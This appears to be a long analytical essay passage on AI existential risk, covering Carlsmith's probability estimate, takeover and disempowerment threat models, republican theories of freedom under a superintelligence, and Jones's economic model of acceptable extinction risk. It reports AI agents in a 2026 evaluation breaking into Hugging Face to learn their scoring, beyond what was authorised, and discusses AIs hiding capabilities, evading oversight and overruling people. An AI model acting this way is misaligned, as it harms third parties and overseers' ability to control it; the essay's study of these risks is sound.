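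In April 2021, Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He split the route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He defines powerful AI agents as systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They need not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

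| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
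| Misaligned agents permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. By November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, this time without a date.

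The first two steps concern whether people will build powerful agents at all. Without them, his 2021 figures put the chance of catastrophe at 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%, once people can build such agents and want to. This is closer to the number that belongs in Anna's and Ben's calculations. It depends heavily on two 40% guesses, one about how hard alignment is and the other about whether people could stop a disaster that had already begun.

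Splitting the path to catastrophe into steps can itself lower the estimated probability, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100% and so each added step tends to reduce the total. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. If reaching safety required four things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 41%. Carlsmith was aware of the problem and checked his estimate against versions of the argument with fewer steps and more hopeful wording.

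In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it. They think training would almost certainly give it strange goals that nobody chose, and that keeping humans alive would rarely be the best way to achieve them. They also expect success with weaker AIs to offer little protection, because the methods would get their first real test only when used on an AI able to kill everyone.

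They therefore disagree with Carlsmith mainly about his two 40% guesses. He thinks alignment may be manageable and that people may recover from serious failures, while they expect neither with present methods. They predict that everyone will die, whereas Carlsmith also counts it as a catastrophe if humanity survives but permanently loses power. Ngo makes a weaker claim than either. He borrows Russell's comparison of AI to a message from aliens saying they will land within a century. Someone could doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, and still think humanity should prepare.

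Carlsmith does not think anyone should build a superintelligence with present knowledge if others could be stopped from doing so. He says no company has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the alignment problem, but people would struggle to check the AIs' work, and some of the AIs might be working against them. He went to work for Anthropic anyway because he thought he could reduce the danger from inside.

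### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The attack went far beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and OpenAI later paused some of its training.

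Other evidence is more reassuring. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that present systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its safety report on the model, rated the risk from misalignment as low.

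These findings are consistent, because an agent can be willing to break rules without being able to do lasting damage. The Hugging Face attack supports the premise about training, because the agents sought information about their score in a way their makers had not intended, much like the imaginary AI that sought high marks for its drug reports. The attack does not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own or wanted to rule anyone. People also discovered the attack and responded, as Agar would expect.

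But Agar had also hoped that AIs would restrain one another, as people in a community restrain its dangerous members. In this incident, more than half of the agents joined in. Agar was imagining a variety of AIs, so the incident is not a complete test of his idea, but it does suggest that adding more agents from the same company may not provide much protection.

Good behaviour by present systems should make people less worried about superintelligence, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a training method produces trustworthy AIs. A trustworthy AI would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and an untrustworthy one would pass 80% of the time because it behaves well when watched. A pass should raise confidence in the method to about 55%, and a failure should lower it to about 5%. Passing would justify much more confidence if untrustworthy AIs usually failed the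 test. Nobody yet knows how to design such a test for a superintelligence, or whether results from weaker systems would carry over.

### Can theory predict what an AI will do?

Amodei thinks pessimists put too much trust in theory. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his companion essay to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he takes misalignment and other risks of AI seriously, but complains that people who don't build AI every day misjudge "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". An AI learns from millions of situations, and researchers have repeatedly failed to predict what it will learn from them. He therefore doubts the theory that AIs will seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

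In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that nobody ever denied there were complications. He says that if Amodei's years in the laboratory have taught him that the complications will work in humanity's favour, Amodei should explain how. Otherwise, Häggström thinks, Amodei is asking people to accept his authority. Häggström also objects to Amodei's saying that his opponents believe AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity, since many of them claim only that it might.

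Amodei's complaint is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that disaster is nearly certain, but it weakens the four premises much less. If even the people who build AI cannot predict how training will turn out, they have more reason to worry about a system they cannot fully test. For example, Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence might hide how intelligent it was. He is answering Amodei's claim that people in the industry, himself included, would know if his "country of geniuses" existed.

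### Would everyone die?

A misaligned superintelligence might take control but leave people alive. Earth is a tiny part of the resources that such an AI could eventually reach, so it might give up very little by sparing humanity. Even a slight concern for people, acquired in training, might be enough for it to do so. The AI might also keep people alive because they were useful, or because it expected to meet other powerful agents who would object to their deaths.

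The counterargument is that an AI could kill people without ill will, like the one in Bostrom's paperclip example. Sotala and Yampolskiy say in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) that indifference to human survival would be enough. Carlsmith does not think an AI would need to want people as raw material. It might kill them because they were trying to stop it, or damage the food, water or climate they depend on. Slight concern for people would not protect them unless it was concern for something like their actual welfare. An AI that cared a little about human smiles might keep people in a condition they would hate.

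Anna counts only her own life, so she would lose much less if a misaligned AI took control but let her live out her 40 years in comfort than if it killed her. For people who care about humanity's future, permanent loss of control could still be a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that such a loss would be catastrophic at 95%, allowing that the AIs might create something valuable.

### Dangers from an AI that obeys

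If engineers solved all these problems and built a superintelligence that did exactly what it was told, whoever gave the orders could become more powerful than any ruler in history. A general who plans a coup today needs thousands of soldiers, some of whom may refuse to shoot, as well as officials to run the country and workers to pay for it. With obedient AIs doing these jobs, he could manage without anyone's cooperation. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AGI could give the groups controlling it overwhelming military, economic or political power.

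The makers' good intentions would be little protection, because the makers might not keep control of the AI. A government could seize the company, a thief could steal the AI, or the founders could change once nobody could oppose them. Rivals might also attack before the AI was finished. Keep The Future Human describes how a nuclear-armed state that saw another country about to gain unbeatable AI would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war. That would be true even if the other country's leaders sincerely promised to use the AI for everyone's benefit.

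Agar takes this danger more seriously than the danger of a hostile superintelligence. He proposes giving AIs a moral education so that they refuse an owner's order to kill. But an AI that can refuse a bad order can also overrule people when its own moral judgement is wrong, as in the expulsion example. Engineers could try to build an AI that refused only the worst orders, but they would then have to trust it to recognise which orders those were.

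*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials, workers and customers, and people can use that dependence to demand better treatment. If AIs could fill nearly all of these roles more cheaply, institutions could keep running while responding less and less to what people wanted.

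Imagine a country where workers pay most of the taxes. A general strike would soon leave the government short of money, so it has to listen to them. Over twenty years, AI companies replace the workers and come to pay nearly all the tax. People still vote, but a strike no longer costs the government anything, and the companies' AIs draft the laws and produce most of the news that voters see. No one has broken the law or disobeyed an order. If the government then cuts people's incomes, voting may be the only power they have left, and they may depend on AI for most of what they know about the candidates.

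Each step in handing decisions over to AIs might look sensible at the time. A company director whose competitors let AIs make decisions will lose business if she insists on making every decision herself. The AI's advice is usually better than hers, so eventually she just approves it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that growing reliance on AGIs would make them ever harder to replace, even if they stopped being obedient.

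This outcome is less certain than the example makes it seem. Voters could tax AI companies, give every citizen a share in them, or reserve certain decisions for humans. But they would have to act while they still had influence, and countries that adopted these measures might fall behind others. A benevolent superintelligence might protect people from both a tyrant and an indifferent economy, but they would then depend on its goodwill.

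## Would people still be free under a superintelligence that cared about them?

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence, even one that cared about them, and he draws on an old idea of freedom. The ancient Romans considered a slave unfree even if his master, or *dominus*, let him do as he pleased for years, because he could do so only while his master allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this idea into a modern theory called republicanism, after the Roman republic. Under this theory, people might be unfree even if a superintelligence left them alone, whereas a more familiar theory holds that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

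### Open doors and a doorkeeper

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared the options in a choice to doors. He held that you are free if all of them are open, including the ones you don't want to go through. Otherwise, he argued, a prisoner could become free just by learning to enjoy prison. His point would matter with a superintelligence that was good at changing what people want. People might be happier if it closed off most of their options and made them content with the rest, but they would not be freer.

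Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, objects that open doors are not enough for freedom. If a doorkeeper can shut any door whenever he likes, you depend on his permission even if you get through every door you try. The doorkeeper need not use force, because Pettit says that someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, attach a penalty to it or mislead you about it. A superintelligence that only gave advice could therefore still be a doorkeeper if it was able to deceive people whenever it chose.

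The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two cases that are awkward for Berlin's theory. In one, a slave learns to read his master's moods and keep him pleased, so the master interferes with him less and less. Berlin's theory implies that the slave is becoming freer, though it seems more natural to say that he is better off but still a slave. In the other, an empire has complete power over a colony but hardly uses it. The colonists win independence, and their own government passes more laws than the empire did. Berlin's theory implies that independence has made them less free.

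Some philosophers reply that Pettit's account is just a complicated way of saying that people want *secure* protection from interference. On this view, the slave is unfree because his master might change his mind. Republicans disagree because they want to reduce the master's power, and improving his character does not do that. The Encyclopedia mentions the old "mirrors for princes", books meant to improve the character of rulers. Much alignment research resembles them, since it tries to give a very powerful agent good goals.

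This disagreement matters little in practice with human masters, because none of them is perfectly reliable, but it matters a great deal with a superintelligence that is truly and permanently benevolent. If freedom is only secure protection from interference, people living under such a machine could be completely free.

### When does power become domination?

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit says one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. This definition has three conditions, and the word "arbitrary" causes the most confusion.

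Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can now keep her from drinking tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. If he had taken the keys because he thought she drank too much, he would be dominating her, even if he was right.

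A state can also interfere without dominating. It makes people pay taxes they would rather not pay, but citizens can share control of the state by voting, suing, protesting and publishing criticism. Pettit puts great weight on this ability to contest decisions. He thinks it should let people who lose an argument over a law blame bad luck, rather than suspect that someone hostile or indifferent to them is in charge.

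The remaining condition concerns which choices matter. Pettit focuses on basic liberties, such as speaking your mind, practising a religion, moving house and changing jobs. He does not expect people to be safe from every petty annoyance. He proposes the "eyeball test" to judge whether people have enough protection in these liberties. They do if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them.

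The test is about reasons more than feelings. A timid person may fear a neighbour who has no power over her, and a brave slave may stare his master down. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that people may find out only afterwards that someone had been dominating them. If a superintelligence had the power to overrule everyone, people would be unfree even if nobody ever noticed that power.

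### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies the theory to a friendly superintelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and defeat their attempts to stop it.
3. Being friendly would affect how it used this power, but it would have the power all the same.
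4. It would therefore dominate people, and they would not be free.
5. Freedom matters enough that this is a strong reason not to create one.

He concludes that people should halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He does not claim that freedom outweighs everything else, and he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But he complains that those who list the benefits of a friendly AI rarely mention that people would give up their freedom in exchange.

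Sparrow takes the second step of his argument from writers who fear that AI will kill everyone, and he calls it an article of faith among them. If engineers found a reliable way to restrain a superintelligence, that step would be false and the argument would fail. So the argument is aimed at people who don't expect to be able to control the machine and are counting on its kindness.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would not leave people free merely by interfering only when it was in their interests, since a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. Following Pettit, he says that people can be free under another's power only if they can effectively challenge it.

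Sparrow sees some merit in letting people choose the goals and having the AI find the best way to reach them, but he says that listening to people is not enough to keep them free. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and they have to be able to stop it when they are not convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult people only for as long as it wanted to.

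Engineers might instead build an AI that could never turn against people. Sparrow argues that people would still be at the AI's mercy if it would never want to harm them but could do so if it wanted to. They might still be free if its design made it unable to want to harm them. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with that limit would be an agent at all. Any mistakes in its desires would also be permanent.

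His doubt about agency is not very convincing. Morgan Luck points out in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. The danger of permanent mistakes is much more serious, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom's example of the slave-owning Greeks shows.

### Three ways to live with a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's health service, and Clara, who is 60, wants to refuse a treatment that would probably give her another 50 years. Deciding what happens to her own body is surely one of her basic liberties. The AI could interfere with her decision by treating her by force, stopping her pension until she agreed, or exaggerating the dangers of refusal. Whether it dominates her depends on who controls its power to interfere.

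Suppose first that the public can vote to switch the AI off. If it treated Clara against her will, she could complain, journalists could investigate and voters could shut it down. An AI under this kind of control would not dominate her, any more than a well-run state does. But the control would work only if voters could find out what had happened, and an AI able to mislead Clara could probably mislead them too. Voters would also need to be able to manage without the AI, and Minsky doubted that a country could do so once a computer ran its economy. If a president or a company controlled the switch instead, Clara would have a human master.

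In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) explains why voters might lose control even with good institutions. He imagines a superintelligence that tries to do its job, has a narrow constitutional task, and needs people to renew its authority regularly. Human institutions with special expertise work under similar rules. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still see whether it is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, another may make up for it. Rost argues that with a superintelligence all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the system's work for themselves.

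He also discusses the Roman office of dictator, which the Senate could fill in an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked partly because other Romans expected a dictator to step down and could punish him if he did not. A superintelligence might step down just as promptly, but people could not force it to. Rost's analysis covers only a single superintelligence, and he says several with different aims might check one another. That could help Clara, unless they found it easier to cooperate with each other than with her.

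Suppose nobody could switch the AI off, but its makers had somehow made it incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Clara would have nothing to fear from malice, but the AI might still consider her refusal of treatment harmful to her and treat her anyway. This would be paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good as somebody else judges it. Pettit regards it as a clear example of domination. Sparrow suggests that an AI unable to act against humanity's interests would preserve human freedom, but this seems too generous if the AI decides what those interests are. To protect Clara's freedom, the AI would have to be unable to override her judgement, even to prevent what it considers harm to her.

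In the last arrangement, the AI is kind and nobody can check its power. It accepts Clara's refusal of treatment without fuss, as it has accepted every other patient's. She would be free to refuse under Berlin's theory but not under Pettit's, because she could refuse only with the AI's permission.

Sparrow says that people in Clara's position would be slaves. This sounds like an exaggeration, because real masters beat and sold their slaves, and such abuses seem to be most of what was wrong with slavery. But Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in the United States, gives Sparrow some support. He wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Douglass had suffered both, so his remark cannot show how he would have felt about a master who never mistreated anyone. It is still good evidence that people can hate being in another's power, and not only what is done to them.

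They might not hate it so much if the power belonged to a machine. Pettit discusses a rival theory by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be related in this way. If he is right, a kind AI with power over everyone would not make Clara anybody's inferior, although she might be inferior to any executives who controlled it. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but thinks this is less obvious.

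### Would the same argument rule out God?

Luck explains why it matters so much whether Sparrow is right. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely otherwise. If the best they could hope for was to be hijacked and released after a traumatic few days, they would refuse to board without needing to know the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life under a friendly superintelligence would be bad, there is no point in working out how likely people are to get one.

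But Luck thinks the argument proves too much. He asks readers to imagine a God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence would be. Even if this God never intervened in the world, he could interfere in people's choices, and they would have no control over how he used that power. Neither his goodness nor his willingness to listen would change this, since people could not overthrow him. Nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects that many people will not want to accept this, including some who don't believe in God but would like to.

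A republican could accept this conclusion. Preferring a universe without a master is not contradictory, and someone who already holds that a kind master takes away a slave's freedom may not find the conclusion very shocking. For everyone else, Luck's comparison is a good reason to doubt that being in a superior's power is always too bad for the superior's goodness to outweigh.

The comparison with God is a poor reason to build a superintelligence. Luck's God is good by definition, but a company can only hope that its AI is good. And if God exists, no one decided to put humanity in his power. Pettit similarly says that the state does not dominate people merely because they cannot escape it, since nobody created or maintains the worldwide system of states. A superintelligence would exist because particular people had built it, and they might have kept some influence over its goals. Clara would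 be no more able to resist God than the AI, but she could blame the AI's builders for its power over her.

Luck finds a hint in Pettit's own work that an AI could be a good ruler. In 1997 Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep his ideal republic going. Luck admits that this may be only a figure of speech. Pettit was worried that ordinary people might be too easily corrupted to run institutions full of checks and balances, which doesn't mean he would trust an incorruptible machine to rule without those checks.

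### Should people want to be completely free?

To avoid the conclusion about God, Luck rejects the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. He asks us to compare two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to invent technologies that make life endlessly luxurious. People slowly become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon get one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

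Luck says that the second future is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates people. He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free. The ideal AI would give them as much freedom as it could while still being able to stop them when that was right. It would not step in every time somebody did wrong. Luck thinks it should not interfere with a parent who scolds a child a bit too harshly, because the harm is too small to justify the loss of freedom, but that it should interfere with one who burns a child with a cigarette.

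The example does show that human freedom is not the only thing that matters. The aliens have interests too, and an AI that always sided with humans would help humans dominate them. But republicans already accept that the law should stop people from attacking others, and they do not regard this as domination if citizens share control of the law. While they were still sensible, people could instruct their AI to prevent wars of extermination, much as Andrea gave Bob her keys. Andrea, however, can get her keys back after a day. If humanity could cancel its instruction, a patient enough majority could do so and then attack. If it could not, later generations would live under a power they had no control over. Whether agreeing in advance would make such power legitimate is a separate question. Luck's case is unusual, but it shows a real conflict between keeping people in control and reliably preventing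 an atrocity.

Luck also makes the choice easier by telling us that the AI is right. We could add a third future in which aliens really are about to attack and humanity prepares to defend itself, but the AI mistakes the preparations for the start of an unprovoked war. It stops them, and the aliens win. People in the second or third future would know only that the AI had overruled them and was sure it was right. Being able to contest decisions is valuable mostly because even a well-meaning ruler can be wrong.

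Luck argues that the loss of freedom would not be what made building a friendly superintelligence bad, provided that the AI was the right kind of agent to dominate people. He does not feel "particularly confident" that it would be. He also does not claim that anyone should build one, and says that doing so might be very bad. He and Sparrow both think that power over everyone would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they disagree about whether any agent would be the right one to hold it.

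### Parents and pets

Luck's other example is parents, who have a great deal of power over their children that the children cannot control. Hardly anyone wants to abolish this power. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that getting rid of it entirely would deprive children of things that matter more, such as adequate care and intimacy with their parents. She thinks families should aim for the arrangement with the least domination that still provides these.

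The Encyclopedia draws a different lesson from parenthood. A relationship can be very valuable overall even if some parts of it are not. Laws that gave children rights improved family life by reducing parents' arbitrary power. Parental power therefore looks like a drawback worth accepting for the sake of other benefits. A superintelligence's power could also be a drawback worth accepting, if the benefits were large enough and people couldn't get them any other way.

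In other respects parents are a poor model for a superintelligence. Their power is temporary, and much of its purpose is to prepare the child to do without it. Courts, teachers and relatives can step in if parents abuse it. A superintelligence might have no one above it, and adults do not need raising. Luck stops short of arguing that people are too immature to govern themselves. The comparison would be closer if the AI aimed to make people capable enough not to need it and then gave up its power, but people would have to rely on its goodwill for that too.

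Not everyone minds Minsky's less flattering comparison of people to pets. Luck reports that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would like people to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Sparrow replies that even a pet allowed to roam the whole house can do so only as long as its owner lets it. He expects people would try to please the AI, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react.

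This prediction assumes that people would doubt the AI's kindness, or that it would reward flattery. If the AI had treated everyone well for two hundred years, whether or not they praised it, most people would probably stop thinking about it. Sparrow would then have to argue that they were unfree even though they were neither afraid nor servile. Pettit's theory implies this, but it is harder to see why people who were so comfortable should care. They might care because, unlike pets, they had once been in charge of their future and could no longer do anything about it if the AI turned out to be wrong.

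### The masters people already have

Sparrow compares life under a superintelligence with freedom, but many people are not free now by Pettit's standard. Pettit describes a worker whose employer could fire her for speaking for or against the government. Even if he lets her say what she likes at election time, she is speaking with his permission. Other people depend in the same way on a violent husband, a landlord or a secret police force.

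A superintelligence might free people from some of the power that employers, landlords and governments have over them. If it made everyone rich enough to live without a job, employers could no longer frighten people by threatening to fire them. It could also give every tenant a lawyer as good as the landlord's. *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes using AI to inform voters and represent them faithfully, so that they have more power over their governments. It cites a study by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that more intensive newspaper coverage in the United States left voters better informed and made legislators work harder.

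AI advisers could themselves become masters, though. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has criticised a proposal for personalised AI advisers that would reason together with their users. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a response to him, interprets his objection as being that this would not be enough to protect users from manipulation or interference by bad actors. A voter who gets most of her political information from one adviser has the kind of doorkeeper Pettit describes, whether the adviser is controlled by a company, a government or itself.

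A superintelligence that nobody could check would replace the many masters people have now with a single one. People can sometimes leave a bad employer or escape a bad state, but nobody could leave a superintelligence that controlled the whole world. This would be much worse for some people than for others. Someone in a well-run democracy might give up real control over her government, while someone living under a dictator has almost no such control to lose and could gain a far kinder master. Sparrow's argument should therefore trouble people in democracies more than people living under dictators, at least until the latter have some prospect of becoming free.

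People would also have to decide how much their freedom is worth to them. Anna, from the earlier example, expects to live 40 more years without a superintelligence and 100 with a benevolent one, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Suppose she values a year under an AI that nobody can check at only a fraction *w* of an ordinary year. Building it is then worth

0.9 × (100*w* − 40) − 0.1 × 40 = 90*w* − 40

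ordinary years to her, which is above zero whenever *w* is more than about 0.44. She could dislike having a master a great deal and still choose to build.

Her sum treats freedom as one good among others, as the Encyclopedia does. But the Encyclopedia also notes that the philosopher Rainer Forst has suggested a stricter view, in which non-domination limits what people may do in pursuit of other goods. If he is right, offering Anna more years would not justify putting her under a master.

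## How much risk of extinction would wealth and longer life be worth?

Anna's calculations count only years of life, so a year of luxury counts the same as a year of ordinary comfort. Economists usually want to count wealth as well. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does so with a deliberately simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years. Each year it runs, it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A planner acting for all of humanity has to decide how long to run it before shutting it down for good.

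### When to switch it off

The planner needs a way to compare money with lives. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Such figures come from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is about $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption, a ratio Jones calls v.

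Running the AI for one more year makes everyone 10% richer in every later year, but it also adds a 1% chance that those later years never happen. The value of a year of life, v, is measured in years of consumption. When v is 6, a 1% chance of losing a year is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That loss is smaller than the 10% gain, so the planner keeps the AI running. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and each year of life is more pleasant. Once v reaches 10, the gain and the loss are equal and the planner should stop.

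The same rule follows from a little calculus. Let u(c) be how good a year is for someone who consumes c, with death counting as zero, and let u′(c) be how much one more unit of consumption would improve it. Jones simplifies by making all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays the same for ever. If the AI runs for T years with growth rate g and yearly risk δ, consumption is c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is its present level, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise

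e^(−δT) × u(c).

For those who survive, running the AI slightly longer adds g × c × u′(c) through growth and takes away δ × u(c) through risk. These are equal when

v = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The number of people and the weight given to later years drop out, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. Americans already value a year of life at six years' consumption, so the planner should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The cutoff is about 1.7% a year, and nobody can estimate the danger precisely enough to know whether a real AI would be above or below it.

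### Why wealth runs out of value

At a 1% yearly risk, the planner's answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion, written γ. If γ is 1, which they call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves a year by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling improves it by only half as much as the doubling before. Jones's results for 10% growth and 1% yearly risk are:

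| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Let c be consumption, with today's American average set at 1. When γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, so v reaches 10 when ln c is 4, or when consumption is about 55 times today's average. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, and consumption has to rise by only 57% for v to reach 10.

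The answer changes so much because the value of wealth has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Jones illustrates this in the slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by saying that we do not need a fourth flat-screen television. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. The average American is already at 6, and nobody can get above 7 however rich they become. More money can therefore add little to the average American's life, but death would take away all of its value.

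When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling, so enough growth can justify almost any danger. If an AI could make everyone infinitely rich at once, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that logarithmic utility is the right guide to this kind of decision.

Evidence from people's behavior also points to a higher number. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that most estimates for individuals are above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a run of about 8 years, which would multiply consumption by 2.25 at a total risk of about 8%. But Growiec and Prettner warn that people's willingness to see their consumption vary over time may not tell us how much extinction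 risk humanity would accept.

A planner who cannot tell whether γ is 1 or 2 should lean towards the shorter run. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and life today scores 100, Jones's formulas give the 40-year run an expected score of 112 and the 4.5-year run 103 if γ is 1. If γ is 2, the scores are 78 and 101. Wrongly choosing the short run would therefore lose 9 points, compared with 23 for wrongly choosing the long run.

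### Why longer life does not

Jones's second model gives AI credit for medicine too. The planner now makes a single choice, either to adopt the AI permanently or never to use it, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and the death rate may fall by half, so that people live 200 years on average. The highest risk the planner should accept is then:

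| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For a planner with γ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth. Spending more improves a year only up to a ceiling, and near that ceiling extra consumption is almost worthless. Extra years have no such limit, since ten more years at the same standard of living would each be as good as this one.

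Longer life accounts for most of the 29%, and extra wealth for the rest. Jones counts each year as worth 1% less than the one before and assumes each person has a 1% chance of dying every year. A stream of equally good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A planner could accept a 25% chance of losing those 67 years and still expect 50.

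These figures can be compared with Carlsmith's estimate, which implied about a 10% chance of catastrophe once people can build powerful AI agents and want to. A planner with a γ of 2 should refuse that risk if AI brings only wealth, but accept it if AI also halves the death rate. Bostrom, who expects much longer lives than Jones does, concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

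But Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 50 years anyway, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the 25% in the short calculation would fall to about 16%. If an AI could cure diseases without being able to take over the world, the case for accepting the risk would be much weaker still.

A deeper objection is that Jones treats death and extinction as "in the same units". His planner is indifferent between a disease that kills 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, and that the acceptable risk would be lower if they are right. Growiec and Prettner add that a population can have children to replace people who die one at a time, but nobody is left to do so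 after extinction.

The acceptable risk also depends on how the planner weighs later generations. When Jones discounts the future much less, the planner accepts risks above 90% for halved mortality, because long lives for everyone yet to be born then count for a great deal. Harsimony used versions of the same model that treat population growth differently and got acceptable risks from 8% to 52%.

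### If the danger does not end

Jones's second model assumes that people who survive the start are safe from AI forever. This would make sense if the only danger were that the AI had bad goals from the beginning and acted on them immediately. But an AI might wait years before attacking people, or damage the conditions they need to live.

A permanent danger makes a large difference. If the AI in the second model brought a yearly extinction risk that never went away, a planner with γ at 2 should accept no more than about 0.1% a year. If the AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be about 0.6%. The limit rises by 0.5 points, exactly as much as the ordinary death rate falls, because the model treats ordinary deaths and extinction risk as the same thing.

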